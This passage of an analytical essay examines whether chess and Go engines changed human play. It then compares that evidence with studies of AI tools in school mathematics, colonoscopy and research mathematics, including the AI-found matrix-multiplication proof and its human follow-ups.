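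Another part of the rise may come from a trend that predates the pandemic. Among those same pairs, the draw rate was already rising by about 0.4 percentage points a year. The midpoints of the two periods are about five years apart, so the trend alone would have added roughly two of the four points. In the full sample, the earlier trend was only 0.2 points a year, which would explain about one point of the 4.3-point rise and leave most of it unexplained.

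In March 2024, the international chess federation FIDE raised ratings below 2,000 because it was concerned about rating deflation, in which the same rating comes to represent a stronger player than before. Players rated 1,700 gained 120 points, while those rated 2,000 or above gained none. This also supports the idea that players rated 1,700 had become stronger, but deflation can happen without any new engine. For example, improving newcomers may take points from established players whose own skill hasn't changed.

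The rise in draws is well supported, and shared improvement could reasonably explain at least part of it. The case that Stockfish 12 caused it is much weaker. Researchers could test this by comparing countries where tournaments stopped for a long time with countries where they soon resumed. If the engine was responsible, draws should have increased by about the same amount in both. Researchers could also score the moves in drawn games and check how long the games lasted, since better defence would reduce the losses per move and a greater willingness to agree to draws would shorten the games.

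### AlphaZero and the rook's pawn

AlphaZero impressed elite players, but it is harder to show that it changed how they play. The usual example is advancing the h-pawn, which starts in front of the king's-side rook. AlphaZero often pushed this pawn far up the board to attack the enemy king. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports that top players seemed to do this more often afterwards, but calls the evidence anecdotal.

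Carlsen is the best-known case. In June 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". From 2018 he more often gave up pieces or pawns for long-term activity, which players usually avoid because the outcome is hard to calculate. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he played 125 games without a loss and won 42.

AlphaZero's published games can explain only part of this. DeepMind had released only ten games when the streak began, and it released another 200 at the end of that year. But Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same methods, became available in 2018, so Carlsen may have learned similar ideas from it.

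His moves didn't become more accurate either. *Computers and chess masters* finds that he played some of his best chess in 2018 and 2019 but was slightly better in 2012 and 2013. A new style could still have helped him if it led to positions that were harder for both sides, since his accuracy might have stayed level while his opponents' fell. Comparing his opponents' mistakes against him with their mistakes against other elite players would show whether this happened.

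Advancing the pawns near one's own king was not completely unfamiliar to grandmasters. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study that taught AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters, includes a puzzle in which AlphaZero pushes the g-pawn and later the h-pawn. One grandmaster found the g-pawn push without help but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same idea. Engines may have done more to make such moves accepted than to introduce them.

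The advance of the rook's pawn would be easy to study. Researchers could count how often elite players pushed it past the middle of the board in the first twenty moves, and see whether the rate changed after December 2017. They would need to start the count well before that date, in case the advance was already becoming popular.

### Preparation and uniformity

After 2016, Go players began to leave familiar openings sooner, but chess players now seem to leave them later. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* says that players now take longer to get from their home preparation to original moves, and that fewer games in top tournaments have a winner. It attributes both to stronger engines, huge collections of games and the growth of opening theory, but gives no figures for either change.

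The structure of the two games probably explains much of the difference. A chess player prepares a single line of moves involving the whole board, and an engine can extend that line by several moves while keeping it just as familiar to other players who study the same opening. In Go, the moves played in the four corners can combine in so many ways that nearly every game soon reaches a new position.

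As in Go, the first new move in a game would come later as recorded games accumulate, even without engines. *Computers and chess masters* uses a commercial database of almost 10 million games, about eighty times as many as the Go archive. A fair comparison would check each year's games against the same number of earlier games.

The Berlin Defence, a way for Black to meet one of White's most common openings, shows how engines could narrow the choice of openings. Vladimir Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 title match against Kasparov, when engines rated the resulting endgame about a pawn better for White. Modern engines rate most of these positions as equal, and AlphaZero strongly favours the defence. Kramnik recognised its strength before engine evaluations reflected it, but those evaluations now give every player a reason to choose it.

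*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* measures how many more plausible moves players would have if the rules changed. For each position, AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to every legal move, and the formula that Beheim used for Go openings converts these probabilities into an equivalent number of equally plausible moves. Without castling, the move that brings the king to safety beside a rook, each side would have at least one more plausible move at every turn in the first ten moves. The Berlin Defence would then lose much of its appeal. Organisers in Chennai held the first tournament without castling in January 2020. Fischer random chess, an older variant, shuffles the starting position so that players can't rely on prepared openings.

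*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people, 60% of whom agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced the variety of playing styles in chess. Most respondents were students and staff who played in an international university tournament in Bologna in September 2025. The rest included arbiters and independent experts, some of whom answered online after the event.

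The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 50 answers would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The wording may also have encouraged agreement, because respondents first read that players increasingly converge on the same engine-approved moves. When Frisoni and colleagues asked whether players can be recognized from their moves, they left out earlier evidence to avoid influencing the answers.

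Although 92% of respondents believed that playing styles exist, they largely agreed on a style for only four of ten leading grandmasters. This could be because modern players have become alike, or because style was always partly a matter of reputation. Asking the same people to classify anonymous games from 1985 and 2025 would help show which explanation is right.

Chess has enough recorded games to measure uniformity directly. Researchers could take the index that showed convergence in Go corners and calculate it for the first ten moves of chess games, by year and level of player. A steady rise in uniformity since the 1990s would suggest that databases and preparation in general were responsible, while a break in the trend after 2018 or 2020 would suggest that neural-network engines were.

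## What do the games predict for human skill in other fields?

Go professionals improved their openings under unusually good learning conditions, and hardly any other field has all of them. In schools, people who practise with AI often do worse once they lose access to it, unless the tool makes them work for the answer. Studies of doctors have produced conflicting results. Mathematicians took only weeks to rework and extend a major AI proof, but it is unknown whether they have become better at mathematics themselves.

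### Five conditions that held in the games

Feedback from an engine is fast and exact, which lets players correct opening mistakes that match results rarely reveal. The rules are fixed, so a lesson learned in 2018 is still true in 2021. Corner positions recur in every game, which may be why openings improved much more than later play.

Superhuman engines are cheap to use, and Go and chess players seem to have improved only with machines stronger than themselves. Professionals also earn their living from matches, so they have a reason to spend hours on dull review.

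The ban on engine help during matches probably matters most. If players could consult KataGo at the board, the best way to win would be to copy it, and studying would be a waste of time. Under the ban, players can benefit from an engine only by learning from it. The ban also keeps professionals in practice, because they make about a hundred decisions per game without help.

The Go records can't show which of these conditions were necessary, because all five held for nearly every professional at once. Other fields lack at least one of the five, so comparing them with Go is useful, though they also differ from Go in many other ways.

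| Condition | Professional Go | School mathematics | Colonoscopy | Research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, exact feedback | A score for every move | The right answer at once | Alerts during the examination, but no list of what the doctor missed | Software can check a finished proof |
| Fixed rules and recurring tasks | Yes, especially in corners | Yes | Similar tasks, varied patients | Fixed rules, but each problem needs solving only once |
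| Machine stronger than the learner | Yes | Usually | Unclear for experienced doctors | On some major problems |
| Reason to practise | Income from matches | Grades, but none in some experiments | Indirect | Credit for new results |
| Work without the machine | In every match | In supervised tests | Not required | Not required |

### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

The best-known school trial tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils access to it while they practised mathematics. Two of the researchers also ran the chess trial in which a button revealed the best move. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the school trial took place in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions.

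Pupils with an ordinary AI chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% lower when they later worked without it. A second version of the chatbot, with instructions designed to protect learning, raised practice scores by 127% and removed most of the later harm.

The second version mostly prevented a loss, although it is often cited as the solution. Practice scores more than doubled, but almost none of that gain remained when pupils worked alone. Scores achieved with AI are therefore a very poor measure of learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

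Newer experiments suggest the same, though the effect may be smaller. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some participants had a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

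The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and solving three was much easier with a chatbot. They dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In a second experiment, they screened people before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

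Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This result resembles that of the chess trial, in which answers on demand reduced learning.

But people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who reported not using it solved 89% of the later problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although neither group had help. The non-users must have been keener or more able in some way that the pretest didn't measure. The people who wanted answers scored 12 points below the control group, and existing differences between the groups could explain that gap too.

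These experiments also lacked the incentives that Go professionals have. Participants knew that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and they weren't warned that they would lose the chatbot. Researchers could imitate Go more closely by announcing the unaided test in advance and paying participants according to their scores. If the harm then disappeared, the incentive and the ban on AI help would matter more than the design of the tool.

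Some studies have found benefits or mixed results. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though its gains didn't differ significantly from those of the group with human hints. In a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved play while it lasted but gave no reliable advantage afterwards. However, people who thought aloud to the AI on at least 40% of their turns finished unaided games with 1.78 more discs than people who had never had help. Because they chose to work this way, thinking aloud may not have caused the difference.

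Studies of other tasks have found similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

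### Supervised tests did not protect learning

If banning help were enough to preserve skill, students who face supervised tests should keep learning. The largest study of this, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen.

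In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In college placement tests, students also answered word problems faster when unsupervised, but not when supervised. This is good evidence that students saved time by using chatbots, not by becoming more fluent.

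The students also seem to have learned less. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously answered 70% correctly, they would now answer about 64% correctly. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

Rismanchian and colleagues think AI is the only likely cause, because the same calculation shows an 85% rise in the odds when tests are unsupervised. But that rise shows only that students use chatbots when nobody is watching. If students had become worse at word problems for another reason, such as weaker reading, supervised scores would still fall and unsupervised scores could still rise. The two kinds of problem had similar trends before ChatGPT, which makes another cause less likely, although a sample this small could hide a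 modest difference.

If AI did cause the fall, banning help in the final test isn't enough to make people learn. Students often have to finish homework as well as pass the test, and a chatbot finishes it quickly. A Go professional gains nothing by copying the engine's moves to get through a training session, because only matches count. The ban seems to protect skill when people are rewarded almost entirely for unaided performance.

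### Doctors who look for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The study compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with later ones done without the software. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about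 39 more of those 648 patients.

The comparison wasn't randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many were sedated. Zhou points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal differences could have affected the results.

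A Norwegian trial measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres during colonoscopy before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first after adjusting for which doctor did each examination.

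The trial was large enough to suggest that a big loss of skill among experienced doctors is unlikely. After the software was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. The evidence on less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

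Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may be less attentive without the software only during periods when they also use it for other patients. A Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, casts doubt on this. They followed doctors who alternated between rooms with and without the software for three years, and analysed 4,712 patients. Detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers suggest that these doctors may have learned from the software, but three years of ordinary experience could have had the same effect.

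The studies also measured different outcomes. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so any loss was mainly in less advanced growths. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. Doctors may have become worse at spotting small polyps but not large ones. The Norwegian researchers could check this if the pathology records include the smaller polyps.

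Experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with polyp-detection software than without it, so they had little to learn from it. Less experienced doctors did better with the software but showed no clear benefit after they stopped using it. The software's alerts appear while the doctor is still searching, whereas Go players often see the engine's evaluation only after choosing a move. Doctors could do the same by recording an examination and, after finishing it, replaying it with the software's alerts to see what they missed.

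Banning software help would also do more harm in medicine than in Go. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. Doctors who turned it off to stay in practice could miss adenomas, so training on recorded examinations is a better way to preserve their skill.

### Mathematics after the AI proofs

Research mathematics is the closest current parallel to Go, because AI has found results that people had sought for decades, and people can study how it found them. One example is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to below 2.81 in 1969, and later work lowered it to about 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 2.25.

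Other researchers soon reworked the proof. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended it from complex numbers to every field (any number system with the usual arithmetic) and to rectangular matrices. They showed how to multiply an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² one in only slightly more than n⁴ operations, where n⁴ is the number of entries in the answer. They also proved that no combination of the argument's ingredients allowed by its rules can give a lower exponent. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) found a simpler version of the proof that avoids some of the original's abstract mathematics.

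The original proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit algorithm. Pass started from a trick in OpenAI's proof that computes three polynomial products with one multiplication, and generalised it to c + 2 products with c multiplications.

Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c+1₎. Pass first combines neighbouring ones into only c polynomials, Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, and multiplies A by each of these. Shifting the results and adding them cancels everything in the middle:

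AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + z^(c−1)·AE₍c₎ = AP₁ − z^c·AP₍c+1₎.

If c is large enough, the two remaining products don't overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and then work out the others one by one. There is also an empty stretch between them, where Pass fits part of one more product. Repeating such steps gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already slightly below the old record, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm is still impractical because its hidden constants are enormous.

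People followed this proof within weeks, and some went further. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) already cites several other re-proofs and extensions. This speed is evidence against the common fear that people won't be able to follow AI in mathematics, which Fortune (2026) describes as reaching "places where the human mind can't follow". But this is only one proof, and at 13 pages it is an easy case, so it can't show that people will be able to follow every AI proof.

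Like the new Go openings, the new proof also partly combines familiar pieces. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches OpenAI's released proofs for reusable tools, traces one central step to three existing techniques. Experts called the method in another AI result, on distances between points in the plane, "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

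A proof should be easier to learn from than an engine's move, because it contains the reasons. A reader can check each step and see where it would fail. This may be why mathematicians could use the result quickly, while Go professionals improved very little in the year they had only AlphaGo's games.

Reworking a proof is still different from becoming a better mathematician, just as explaining AlphaGo's move 37 is different from playing better in the next tournament. Go players could use a new corner pattern in their next game. A mathematician doesn't need to prove the same theorem again, and so benefits only by applying the idea to a different problem, which is harder.

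Mathematics also does not ban help from AI. *Sparse Matrix Multiplication Exponent 1.5 in the Low-bandwidth Model* (2026), a paper on a related problem, discloses that its authors used OpenAI's models to design the algorithm, prove the result and check it by computer. For *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in $n^3 / 2^{\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$ Time* (2026), the authors chose the topic and general direction, Google's Gemini 4 agents developed the proofs and drafted the paper, and the authors then checked and edited it.

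Published papers therefore can't serve as a record of human skill in the way that tournament games do. If papers improve, this may mean only that the models improved. Fortune reports that 16 researchers issued the Leiden Declaration in June 2026. It calls for rules on transparency, attribution and peer review. Clear disclosure would help readers see who did what, but it wouldn't show what the authors could have done without the models.

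Researchers could test this directly by giving mathematicians who have studied the polynomial method new problems to solve without AI. Some of the problems should be solvable with the method, and others should only look as if they are. A control group would spend the same time studying an older proof. If the first group did better than the control group on the suitable problems and avoided the method on the others, they would have learned an idea and not just the steps of one proof.

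### Sameness outside games

Engines made Go openings more alike even as individual players improved. Youngblood and colleagues find a similar pattern in experiments on creative work. In one, people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Without AI, every idea was unique, but 94% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine participants independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment, AI help made individual short stories more creative but more similar to one another.

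In one study, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the group's ideas as a whole became less varied. Youngblood and colleagues attribute this to shared sampling, in which many people draw suggestions from the same model and tend to get its most typical ones.

Go players probably converged for a different reason. Engines exposed errors in old corner patterns, and another strong engine would probably rate many of the same patterns as mistakes. But a brainstorming task, such as inventing a toy that uses a brick and a fan, has no single best answer, so using several different models should restore more variety there than in Go. Youngblood and colleagues report some benefit from combining models in a story-writing experiment.

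Mixed groups of people and AI can also produce more varied work. In the same experiment, participants repeatedly chose and rewrote one another's stories. AI-only groups began with the most variety, but mixed groups later overtook them. The AI kept little of the stories it received, while people preserved characters and plots. In a separate search task, AI working alone settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds, and mixed groups outperformed both all-human and all-AI groups.

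Most studies of sameness in creative work only pool the work of people who never met, as Youngblood and colleagues point out. Unlike the Go records, they don't show what happens when people see, copy and reject one another's ideas over several years. They also don't show whether the sameness lasts without AI. Go players choose the same corner patterns even in matches, where they have no engine to consult. Asking the toy inventors for new ideas a month later, without ChatGPT, would show whether their own thinking had converged.

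Greater output can also make up for lower average quality. More than half of new books in 2025 had AI help, and new releases on Amazon had roughly tripled since 2022. Average quality fell, but there were more moderately good books, and by one economic estimate readers gained about 7% more value overall. The collection became more useful even though the average book got worse, which is the reverse of the pattern in the story experiment.

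### What each mechanism predicts

The three explanations for the gains in Go lead to different expectations elsewhere.

| Mechanism | Prediction for another field | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | People improve quickly on short, recurring tasks once AI reveals a better answer, but not on similar cases where that answer is wrong | They improve just as much on the cases where the answer is wrong |
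| Training tools | People who can test their own attempts against AI improve more than those who see only its finished work, and keep the gain without it | Both groups improve equally, or the gain disappears with the tool |
| Change of style | People pick up a general habit from AI and use it on problems for which it gave no example | The habit was spreading just as fast before AI, or appears only in work done with AI |

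Imitation is plausible where an answer is easy to copy and comes up often. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, says that players studied AlphaGo Zero's corner patterns and made them the new norm in top-level play. The equivalent in medicine would be doctors learning to spot a type of polyp that they often overlooked until software repeatedly marked it. If they copied the software without understanding, they would find more of these polyps afterwards but also mistake more harmless folds for them.

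Of the possible explanations, the training-tool one has the most evidence outside games, but that evidence supports only part of it. Tools that withhold answers generally do less harm than tools that supply them. If engines caused the improvement in Go, they made players better than practice without AI would have, and most studies outside games do not show that benefit. Those studies also lasted only between 15 minutes and a few lessons, while Go professionals kept improving for almost three years. A fair trial would last at least a year, require people to commit to an answer before the AI responded, and reward them for their unaided results.

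A change of style isn't always an improvement. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they used detection software, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark a polyp. If this became a habit, doctors would still scan less without the software and would miss more polyps near the edges of the picture. If their gaze returned to normal as soon as the software was off, a lasting change of style couldn't explain the lower detection rate in Poland.
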